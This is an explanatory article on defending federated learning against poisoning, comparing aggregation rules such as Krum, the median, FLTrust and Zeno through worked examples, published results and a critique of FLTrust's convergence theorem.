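# Trust Scores and Reputation as Defences Against Poisoning in Federated Learning

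## Why does a server need something to trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, notes that Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank to rate the credit of small firms.

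By design, the server never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot check that a client trained honestly, or that it trained at all.

### One round, and one bad client

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current model $w$ to all the clients or to a random selection of them.
2. Client $i$ starts from $w$, trains on its own dataset $D_i$ and arrives at a slightly different model $w_i$. It sends back its update, $g_i = w_i - w$, a vector with one number for every parameter of the model.
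3. The server combines the updates into a single one, $g$, and adds it to the model.

The standard way of combining them is FedAvg, the average of the updates weighted by the size of each client's dataset:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, g$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, $N$ is the total over all $n$ clients, and $\alpha$ is a step size that the server chooses. McMahan and colleagues designed the rule for cooperative clients. They knew that some clients in a deployed system would send corrupted updates, but they did not address that problem.

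If a server averages its clients' updates, a single client can control the result. Suppose five clients have datasets of equal size and the model has one parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The fifth wants the average of all five to be −5, so it sends −29, which brings the sum to −25. It could reach any other target the same way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that whenever a rule adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client (one that may send anything, through malice or a fault) can make the result equal any vector. The client has to know what the others sent to hit its target exactly, but it can ruin the model just by sending a very large number.

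### What a bad client sends

These attacks are called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data on the clients it controls and lets training run as usual, while in model poisoning it manipulates the update itself. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that an attacker who controls the update can do everything possible through data poisoning and more, since it can always train on bad data and send the result.

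Attacks can also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack causes chosen errors on chosen inputs and leaves the model's other predictions unchanged.

Label flipping is the simplest untargeted example. In the version that Cao and colleagues tested, a malicious client changes every label $l$ to $M - l - 1$, where $M$ is the number of classes. On MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, every 0 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 6. The attack is fairly mild. With 20 of 100 clients flipping labels, FedAvg's error rate on MNIST rose from 0.04 to 0.06.

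The scaled backdoor is a targeted attack. The attacker copies some of its training images, adds a small pattern (the trigger), relabels the copies as a class of its choice and trains on them. It then multiplies its update by a large factor, which in these tests was the number of clients, so that averaging does not dilute it. Against FedAvg, with data that differed between clients, the model assigned every test image carrying the trigger to the attacker's class. The error on ordinary images was 0.02, compared with 0.04 without any attack, so an operator who watched only the accuracy would have seen a slightly better model.

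*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) ranks targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only a subset of inputs. This ranking is based on lost accuracy, which may not match the harm done. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a self-driving car reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

### Who the bad clients are

Some malicious clients are genuine devices that an attacker has taken over, while others never had a real user. In a Sybil attack, one party registers and controls many fake clients. Gong warns in the slides for a talk, *Secure Federated Learning*, that there can be many such clients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists Sybils as a category beside data and model poisoning, though the categories overlap in practice because a fake client still has to send an update. Sybils matter a great deal because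 they let one party send many updates.

A free-rider has a different motive, which is to get the trained model without contributing anything useful. It might return a vector of zeros or a little random noise, then collect the improved model at the start of the next round. Under FedAvg, it receives the same model as every other client.

### Comparing the clients with one another

A server with no standard of its own can still compare the updates with each other and discard the outliers. Most early defences did this, and three of them are used as baselines in nearly all later work.

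Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the values the clients sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. With the five numbers above, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $k = 1$ drops −29 and 1.2 and gives 0.93, so the attacker has almost no effect on either result.

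Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one whole update and discards the others. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. For each update, it sums the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, then adopts the update with the smallest sum. In the example, with $f = 1$, the sum for each number covers its two nearest neighbours, and Krum returns 1.1. Krum ignores more distant updates because otherwise some colluders could send far-off vectors to shift the group's centre, and another could send an update at the new centre and be selected.

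All three rules assume that most clients are honest and that the honest ones resemble one another. The trimmed mean requires $k$ to be at least the number of malicious clients and below half of all clients, and Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$. Yin and colleagues assume that all clients' data come from one distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the same of the honest updates.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put both assumptions into one quantity, the robustness coefficient of an aggregation rule $F$:

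$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_H \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert g_i - \bar g_H \rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is the set of $n - f$ honest clients and $\bar g_H$ is the average of their updates. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, the denominator is the spread of the honest updates, and the supremum is the worst case over everything the clients could send. The coefficient is infinite for every rule unless $n > 2f$, and no rule can bring it below $f/(n - 2f)$. With 100 clients, this lower bound is one third when 20 are malicious, 2 when 40 are, and 24.5 when 49 are. For Krum with 20 malicious clients, the coefficient is between about 1.6 and 7.8, according to the paper's bounds. Sybils raise the coefficient. The bound on the squared error is the coefficient times the spread of the honest updates, so even a good rule can have a large error when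 honest clients disagree.

Honest clients disagree because their data differ. A phone holds one person's photographs and messages, and McMahan and colleagues already treated client datasets drawn from different distributions (non-IID data) as a defining feature of federated learning. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) separates label skew, where clients hold different shares of each class (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), from domain skew, where the same class looks different from one client to the next.

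### How the comparison fails

An attacker who knows the rule can search for updates that it will accept. Three of the four people behind FLTrust had earlier helped design a general method for this, which Gong describes in his slides. The attacker works out which way the honest updates would move the model, then looks for malicious updates that push the result as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, the attacker shifts every parameter in the wrong direction and adjusts the step size until Krum selects the crafted update. If no size works, the attacker adds more crafted updates near the first, so that Krum counts them as its close neighbours.

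Cao and colleagues ran these attacks on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and split the data in two ways. In the IID split, every client draws from the same mix of digits. In the non-IID split, the clients form ten groups, one per digit, and each image goes to its own digit's group with probability 0.5 and to each of the other groups with probability about 0.056. The error rates were as follows.

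| Rule | No attack (either split) | Attack built for the rule, IID | Attack built for the rule, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

With ten digits, an error of 0.90 is no better than guessing. Krum failed this badly on IID data with a fifth of the clients malicious, well within its limit of $2f + 2 < n$, so a shortage of honest clients cannot be the explanation. A more likely explanation is that the honest updates did not meet another condition in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, which requires them to lie very close to the true gradient (the direction of steepest change in the loss). For 100 clients and 20 attackers, the typical distance must be less than about one thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. Updates computed from small random batches seem unlikely to be that close.

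The median and the trimmed mean held up better, and most of their problems occurred with non-IID data. Honest values vary more in that case, so an attacker can submit values that are further off without them standing out.

These figures come from a team with a rival defence to promote, attacking with its own method, and the attacker in them sees every client's data and updates. But the team also gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not know. The attacker's full knowledge may not matter much. In another set of tests in Gong's slides, Krum's error rose from 0.11 to 0.77 against an attacker who saw everything and to 0.75 against one who saw only its own clients. Keeping the rule secret helps somewhat but is not dependable. On IID data, the attack built for Krum raised the median's error only to 0.07, but on non-IID data, an attack designed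 against FLTrust raised it to 0.90, twice the damage of the attack designed for the median.

Non-IID data can make robust aggregation rules fail even when there is no attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. If about half of the clients hold +1 and the rest hold −1, the true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1. They then trained on MNIST with 20 honest clients and non-IID data, in which the frequency of the digit classes fell steeply from the most common to the rarest. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.75%, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

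Their "mimic" attack exploits the same flaw. Five malicious clients out of 25 copy one honest client in every round. No filter can identify them, because the update they send is genuine. On non-IID data, accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, while undefended averaging kept 92.73%.

A server without a source of trust still has some defences. The same paper proposes bucketing as a repair, in which the server first averages the updates in small random groups and then applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages resemble one another more than the raw updates do, but one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so groups of $s$ can multiply the malicious share by up to $s$. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still lists this loss of tolerance and the extra computation as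 drawbacks of such steps. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the result away from an initial guess, did better than any of the three older rules in the bucketing experiments, reaching 98.78% without an attack and 91.53% under the mimic attack.

The ignored digits also raise the issue of fairness, a word with several uses in this field. Wrongful exclusion means that a defence discards or down-weights honest clients because their data are unusual. Performance fairness means that the finished model should work about equally well for every client. Collaborative fairness means that participants who contribute more should receive better models. A defence can improve one kind of fairness and harm another. For example, a system that gives better models to larger contributors may still flag the only hospital with data on a rare disease as an attacker.

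### An outside reference, or a memory

Gong traces the failures to one root cause: the server cannot rule out any client being malicious. Comparing clients with one another shows only what most of them sent. Two remedies add further evidence.

A server can get a reference independent of its clients by collecting a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and training on it to produce its own update. FLTrust, the best-known system of this kind, weights each client's update by how closely it agrees with the server's. Honest clients then no longer need to be in the majority, provided the server's data represent the task reasonably well.

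The other remedy is to remember how each client has behaved, which systems such as RFFL record as a reputation. The theoretical case for memory is strong. An attacker can add a bias that is too small to detect among the ordinary noise of training in any one round, and repeat it until the model is badly wrong. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied methods, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, that use only the clients' updates and would give the same output if those updates were shuffled among the clients in every round. They showed that for any such method there are problems, even simple convex ones, on which an error remains however long training lasts. This error is proportional to the share of malicious clients and to the variance of the noise.

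The theorem shows that a server with nothing but updates needs some kind of memory, but not that reputation is the right kind. The paper's solution is momentum, a running average of each client's updates, and it describes existing reputation schemes as heuristic. Memory also requires clients to keep their identities, since a Sybil can escape its record by registering again. The paper suggests registering all participants in advance. This differs considerably from the original vision of McMahan and colleagues, in which updates could reach the server without any identifying data. Registration also does not help where secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, shows the server only the sum of the updates.

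Both remedies need a measure of agreement between two updates, and the usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's reference is (4, 3), a vector of length 5. A client that sends (3, 4) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which is close to full agreement. One that sends (−3, 4) is at a right angle to the reference and scores 0, and one that sends (−4, −3) points in the opposite direction and scores −1. The score does not depend on length, so a client that sends (400, 300) scores 1, just as it would for (4, 3), although the update is a hundred times as large and would dominate an average. A defence that relies on cosine similarity therefore also has to limit the size of updates.

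## How does FLTrust turn a small clean dataset into trust scores?

In every round of FLTrust, the server trains on the root dataset much as a client would train on its own data. Cao and colleagues presented the method at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2021. About six months before the FLTrust paper appeared, *ByGARS* (2020) had proposed scoring clients against data held by the server, also for any number of attackers.

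### The aggregation rule

Once the server has sent out the current model $w$, a round has four steps.

1. Each client $i$ trains and returns its update $g_i$. The server trains the same model on its root dataset $D_0$, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and obtains the server update $g_0$.
2. The server gives each client a trust score, $TS_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own: $\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$.
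4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights, and moves the model by $\alpha$ times the result:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, g$$

Clients do not choose the direction of the server update $g_0$. Even if attackers damaged $w$ in earlier rounds, $g_0$ still points from the current model towards a better fit to clean data.

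The trust score can be read as a simple test of whether an update is useful. If the server takes a single training step, $g_0$ is the direction in which the loss on its batch of root data falls fastest. A small move along an update that has a positive cosine with $g_0$ would also lower that loss. If the cosine is negative, the move would raise the loss, and FLTrust discards the update by setting its trust score to zero.

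Rescaling limits the size of client updates, which cosine similarity ignores. It also lengthens short updates, on the assumption that these are more likely to come from honest clients and that enlarging them reduces the attackers' influence. Because the weights add up to 1, the aggregate is never longer than the server's update $g_0$, so the server limits how fast the model changes. Once the model fits the root data well, $g_0$ becomes short and every client's contribution shrinks with it.

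Unlike FedAvg, FLTrust does not weight clients' updates by dataset size, so a client gains nothing by claiming to hold more data than it does.

The formula is undefined in two cases. If every trust score is zero, the average is zero divided by zero. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial study with its own implementation, applies $g_0$ in such a round. An implementation also needs a rule for a free-rider that returns a vector of zeros, because that vector has no direction.

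### Two honest clients and two attackers

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server update is $g_0 = (2, 0)$. Clients A and B are honest, and C and D are attackers.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine with $g_0$ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| B | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| C | (−50, 0) | 50 | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |
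| D | (60, −80) | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

The scores add up to 2, and the weighted average is (1.36, 0.48). A plain average of the four original updates would have been (5.25, −17.5), mostly because of D's update.

C, which tried to reverse the model's progress, has no effect. D gains nothing from its length, because after step 3 its update is as long as everyone else's. But D has the same score as A, because the server's own update is zero in the second parameter and the two clients' updates deviate from it by the same angle on opposite sides, so the server has no grounds for preferring A. Without D, the aggregate would have been about (1.43, 1.37), so D has removed almost two thirds of the movement in the second parameter, which both honest clients' updates would increase.

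A second client sending D's update would bring the second coordinate to 0, and a third would bring it to −0.3. The first coordinate would stay positive however many joined in. So attackers cannot push the model backwards along $g_0$, but they can push it sideways, and a real model has many sideways directions because its updates have hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

In the same example, clipping at zero prevents C from distorting the aggregate. If C kept its cosine of −1 as a weight, its contribution would be −1 × (−2, 0) = (2, 0), which looks harmless, but it would also reduce the sum of the weights from 2 to 1. The aggregate would then be (4.72, 0.96), more than twice the length of $g_0$. With three attackers like C, the weights would sum to −1 and the aggregate would be (−8.72, −0.96), a large step in the wrong direction.

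FLTrust leaves $g_0$ out of the average, although it is the one update known to be clean. The server could count it as a client with a score of 1, but Cao and colleagues decided against this because the root dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data. In the example, with only A and B present, including $g_0$ would change the aggregate from (1.43, 1.37) to (1.67, 0.80), and much of what the honest clients had learned about the second parameter would be lost.

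### The experiments of 2021

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, counting the IID and non-IID splits of the MNIST digits described earlier as two. The others are Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), CH-MNIST (tissue images from colorectal cancer patients) and HAR (smartphone sensor readings from 30 people doing things like walking upstairs). Most tests had 100 clients, but CH-MNIST had 40 and HAR had 30, one for each person. A fifth of the clients were malicious. Every client took one training step in every round, and training lasted between 1,000 and 2,500 rounds.

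The team gave the server 100 root examples, drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data. That is about as favourable as a root dataset can be, and FLTrust did much worse when the team tested it with heavily biased root datasets.

The table gives error rates. "Worst attack" means the most damaging of three untargeted attacks: label flipping, the attack built for Krum, and the attack built for the trimmed mean and the median. The last column uses whichever of the three older rules (Krum, the trimmed mean or the median) did best on the dataset.

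| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Best older rule, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Without an attack, FLTrust raised the error rate by at most 0.02 over FedAvg. Under attack, its error rate stayed within 0.04 of FedAvg's rate without an attack. Cao and colleagues say this matches FedAvg, which slightly overstates the result on Fashion-MNIST, where an error rate of 0.14 rather than 0.10 means 40% more mistakes. FLTrust has a large advantage over the older rules everywhere, and on CIFAR-10 it is the difference between a usable model and a useless one.

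The comparison in this table slightly favours FLTrust, because it includes attacks designed against the older rules but none designed against FLTrust. The team separately tested an attack tailored to FLTrust, which did no more damage than those in the table, though they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

In the scaled backdoor attack, the trigger worked on at most 3% of test inputs with FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 96% with the trimmed mean or the median. Krum kept the trigger's success rate to at most 7%, but the model trained with it misclassified 44% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images during the attack.

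On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust's error stayed close to that of unattacked FedAvg with up to 90% of clients malicious under the three untargeted attacks, and the backdoor attack still failed at 95%. The attack built for Krum pushed the error of the trimmed mean and the median above 0.85 once 40% of clients were malicious.

FLTrust adds little computation. The clients do no extra work, and the server's extra work grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Zhang and colleagues note that Krum's grows with the square of that number. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust took 6.4% longer to run than FedAvg.

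### Removing one step at a time

Cao and colleagues removed each step in turn on non-IID MNIST to find out which ones matter. The second and third columns give error rates, and "worst attack" means the same as above.

| Version | No attack | Worst attack | Scaled backdoor: error / success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Root data alone, no clients | 0.21 | not applicable | not applicable |
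| $g_0$ included with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
| No clipping at zero | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.08 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 / 0.08 |
| Long updates shortened, short ones left alone | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.01 |

A server that trained only on its 100 root examples reached an error of 0.21, and adding the clients' data removed about three quarters of those mistakes. This comparison matters because federated learning would be unnecessary if the root dataset were good enough to train on alone.

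Clipping was essential even with no attacker present, probably because each update came from a batch of only 32 images, which makes honest clients' cosines noisy and pushes some below zero. The weights can then sum to nearly zero, as in the example with C, and the step becomes far too long or changes sign.

Rescaling updates made little difference against the untargeted attacks, but without it the scaled backdoor attack ruined the model. The attackers had multiplied their updates by 100, and enough of those updates kept a positive trust score to outweigh everyone else's. The attack still failed as a backdoor, with a success rate of 0.08.

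The evidence for scaling up short updates is weak. Leaving them unscaled changed the error by at most 0.01, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion from one dataset.

Including $g_0$ in the average did a little harm under ordinary attacks, as predicted, but the error jumped to 0.94 under Cao and colleagues' attack on FLTrust. This jump is hard to explain, because adding $g_0$ can only turn the aggregate further towards the server's direction. The only explanation they offer is that the root dataset is small.

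*Decoding FL Defenses* surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which it describes as intrinsically robust. FLTrust's main experiments also use other datasets, but its ablation uses only MNIST. The total failures without clipping or rescaling would probably recur on other data, because they are so large and follow directly from the arithmetic, but the smaller differences might not.

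### What the scores look like in practice

The tables published in 2021 give error rates rather than trust scores, but Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded the scores while ten clients fine-tuned the last layer of an already accurate image classifier. Each client held a different mix of hand-drawn sketches, such as circles, stars and clouds. The server had kept 1,000 root images from the earlier, central stage of training. Some clients poisoned their data by relabelling circles as doughnuts or adding a trigger, but otherwise followed the protocol.

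Honest clients' trust scores, averaged over 50 rounds, were between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients' were between 0.16 and 0.29. A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of about 66 degrees, so even an honest update was closer to a right angle with $g_0$ than to the same direction. With a score of 1, $g_0$ would have counted as much as two and a half honest clients.

No client received a score of zero in any round of any run, so FLTrust reduced the malicious clients' influence without excluding them. Their data were mostly clean, so their updates mostly agreed with the server's. With three of the ten clients planting a backdoor, their share of the total weight fell from 34.3% under FedAvg to 18.2% under FLTrust, and the success rate of the trigger fell from 21.9% to 1.8%. The success rate fell much more steeply than the weight, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to FLTrust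 rescaling all updates to the same length. With half the clients malicious, the success rate was 4.0% instead of 31.3%, but it was still rising slowly when training stopped, so FLTrust may have delayed that backdoor rather than prevented it.

The margin between the two groups is so small that it could disappear under less favourable conditions. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that late in training, when updates shrink towards random noise, the cosines of honest and malicious clients overlap completely. This argument is about cosines with the average of the clients' updates, but FLTrust could have the same problem because $g_0$ also shrinks as the model converges and comes from a small sample. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that unusual data can also lower an honest client's score.

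### Does the theorem hold up?

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem, which appears to promise a great deal. Let $w^*$ be the model with the lowest expected loss and $w^t$ the model after $t$ rounds. For any number of malicious clients, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\, \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

If $|1 - \rho| < 1$, the first term fades away and the model ends up within $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$ of the best one. The two quantities are

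$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\,\alpha\,\Delta_2 + 2\,\alpha L\right), \qquad \Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\, \sqrt{d \ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Its gradient must also change at a rate of at most $L$. The constant $\sigma_1$ describes how much the gradient varies between examples at $w^*$. Together, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ limit the error in the server's gradient from using only a sample of the data.

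The number of malicious clients does not appear in the error bound because the proof relies entirely on the server's gradient, $g_0$. Any update with a nonzero trust score, whether honest or malicious, is scaled to the same length as $g_0$ and lies within 90 degrees of it. This limits how far the aggregate can be from $g_0$, which differs from the true gradient only by sampling error. The proof bounds that sampling error using a technique from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), whose own method needs an honest majority.

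The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. It also requires the root data and all the clients' data to come from one distribution. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020), which adapted the proof for another defence, notes this restriction. None of the six experiments meets both conditions. HAR has the only convex model, a logistic regression, but its clients are 30 different people whose data follow different distributions. The only experiment that splits data IID across clients trains a neural network on MNIST.

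The bound is also very loose for models of ordinary size. The network used for CIFAR-10, a ResNet20, usually has about 270,000 parameters. With 100 root examples,

$$\Delta_1 \approx \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 270{,}000 \times 1.79}{100}} \approx 98\,\sigma_1$$

For the HAR model, which has 3,372 parameters, $\Delta_1$ is about $11\,\sigma_1$. The server would need about 970,000 root examples to bring $\Delta_1$ down to $\sigma_1$ for the ResNet20, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Real gradient noise is probably concentrated in far fewer than $d$ directions, so the true error should be smaller, but this does not follow from the theorem. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) finds the same growth in error with the number of parameters in earlier methods that use clean auxiliary data to withstand a majority of attackers.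 The sampling error was larger in the FLTrust experiments because the server computed each $g_0$ from a batch of 32 or 64 root examples, whereas the proof uses all of them.

A more serious problem is that the condition $|1 - \rho| < 1$ can never hold. The proof sets the step size to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the term $2\alpha L$ equal to $\mu/L$. This ratio, call it $x$, lies between 0 and 1, so

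$$1 - \rho \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{x^2}{4}} + x \;>\; 1$$

for every possible $x$. At $x = 0.1$, for example, the middle expression is about 1.099. The proof therefore allows the distance from the best model to grow in every round, even if the root dataset is infinitely large. Another step size would not help. In the worst case, a perfect gradient step multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by no less than $1 - \alpha\mu$. The proof then adds $2\alpha L$ for what the attackers might do, and that is always more than the $\alpha\mu$ gained.

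The trouble starts in the first lemma, which bounds the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient $\nabla F$:

$$\lVert g - \nabla F \rVert \le 3\,\lVert g_0 - \nabla F \rVert + 2\,\lVert \nabla F \rVert$$

In the proof, $g$ and $g_0$ are gradients, so they have the opposite sign to updates. If the server's gradient were exact, the first term would be zero, but the second would still allow $g = -\nabla F$, a complete reversal that clipping at zero rules out. Using the full 90-degree limit would reduce the factor of 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, which is still too large for the rest of the argument. The published theorem therefore does not establish that FLTrust converges. FLTrust may still converge, and a proof that also used the honest clients' scores might show this.

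Even a repaired bound of this form would not capture the benefit of federated learning, because it would not improve with more honest clients or with more data on those clients. A server that ignored its clients and followed $g_0$ would have a better guarantee, since its bound would have no term for the attackers, yet its error on MNIST was four times FLTrust's.

A more modest guarantee does hold for any number of attackers, with no assumption about convexity or about the clients' data. The aggregate is never longer than $g_0$, and its component along $g_0$ is

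$$\lVert g_0 \rVert\, \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

which is positive as long as one client has a positive score. When the server update is a single gradient step and $\alpha$ is small enough, the loss on the server's batch therefore still falls in every round. This limits sabotage of the main task, but a backdoor can grow while the model keeps improving on clean data. When Perifanis and Pavlidis made all ten clients malicious, the trigger worked on 50.2% of images with FLTrust and 54.7% without it, and accuracy on ordinary sketches stayed above 96% in both cases.

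## In what other ways can a server use trusted data?

FLTrust scores each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. In an older approach, the server applies each update to a copy of the model and measures the loss on clean data, which tests more directly whether the update helps.

### Scoring an update by the fall in loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, scored each update by how much it would lower the loss on server data, minus a penalty for its size:

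$$\text{score}(g_i) = L_s(w) - L_s(w + \gamma g_i) - \rho\,\lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

Here $L_s$ is the average loss on a small batch of server data, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server discards the $b$ lowest-scoring updates and takes a plain average of the rest. It draws the batch only after the updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to those examples.

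Suppose a model has two parameters, both currently 0, and its loss on the server's data is $\tfrac12[(w_1-4)^2+(w_2-3)^2]$. The loss is now 12.5 and falls fastest in the direction (4, 3). With $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, four clients would score as follows.

| Client | Update | Loss afterwards | Fall in loss | Penalty | Zeno score | Cosine with (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (3, 4) | 1.00 | 11.50 | 2.50 | 9.00 | 0.96 |
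| F | (8, 6) | 12.50 | 0.00 | 10.00 | −10.00 | 1.00 |
| G | (4, −3) | 18.00 | −5.50 | 2.50 | −8.00 | 0.28 |
| H | (0.4, 0.3) | 10.13 | 2.38 | 0.03 | 2.35 | 1.00 |

With $b = 2$, Zeno keeps E and H. F points in exactly the right direction but goes twice as far as it should, so it doesn't reduce the loss and gets the largest penalty. FLTrust would shorten F and give it the full trust score. G raises the loss, but its cosine is positive, so FLTrust would keep it with about 9% of the total weight.

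The server has to choose $b$, which must be at least the number of malicious clients, but setting it higher than necessary weakens the guarantee. In Zeno's convergence theorem, the remaining error from noise in honest gradients is proportional to $(b-q+1)(n-q)/(n-b)^2$, where $q$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. With 20 clients and 8 attackers, this factor is 0.08 for $b = 8$ and 0.94 for $b = 12$.

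Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 or 12 of them faulty, and the server used only four images per round. When 12 clients sent the reverse of their true gradients, plain averaging, the median and Krum all diverged, and only Zeno did not. The attacks were crude, however, and when only 8 clients reversed their gradients, even plain averaging did well because the honest majority cancelled them out. Zeno also made progress when the clients' data were non-IID, but in that test the server had access to the entire training set, which would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

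Later work has changed how the server uses the ranking. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a federated version that weights the surviving updates by dataset size, which would reward an attacker for overstating how much data it has. *FedGreed* (2025) does not need to know the number of attackers, because it selects clients one at a time by their loss on the server's data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also applies only the updates with the lowest loss on the server's data, and assumes at least one honest client in every round. *Bant* (2025) criticizes Zeno's plain average because the result depends heavily on which clients are selected.

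### When clients report one at a time

Zeno needs a full set of updates to rank. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client reports, so it has nothing to compare an update with. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replaced the ranking with a pass mark. The server keeps a reference update $v$, computed from a gradient on its validation data. When a client's update arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, calls the result $g$, and applies it only if

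$$\gamma\, v \cdot g - \rho\,\lVert g \rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\,\epsilon$$

The first term approximates the fall in loss to first order, multiplying the slope by the distance moved and ignoring curvature. The constant $\epsilon$ makes the test more lenient.

The approximation saves the server from running a new candidate model on the validation data for every update. The server needs only one dot product per update and can reuse $v$ for some time. In the experiments, it used a batch of 128 images to refresh $v$ after every 10 accepted updates, an average of 12.8 images per update, while a client processed 128. Xie and colleagues did not test the exact version because it was too slow, so it is unclear how much protection the approximation loses.

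Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test is equivalent to a threshold on their cosine:

$$\cos(v, g) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

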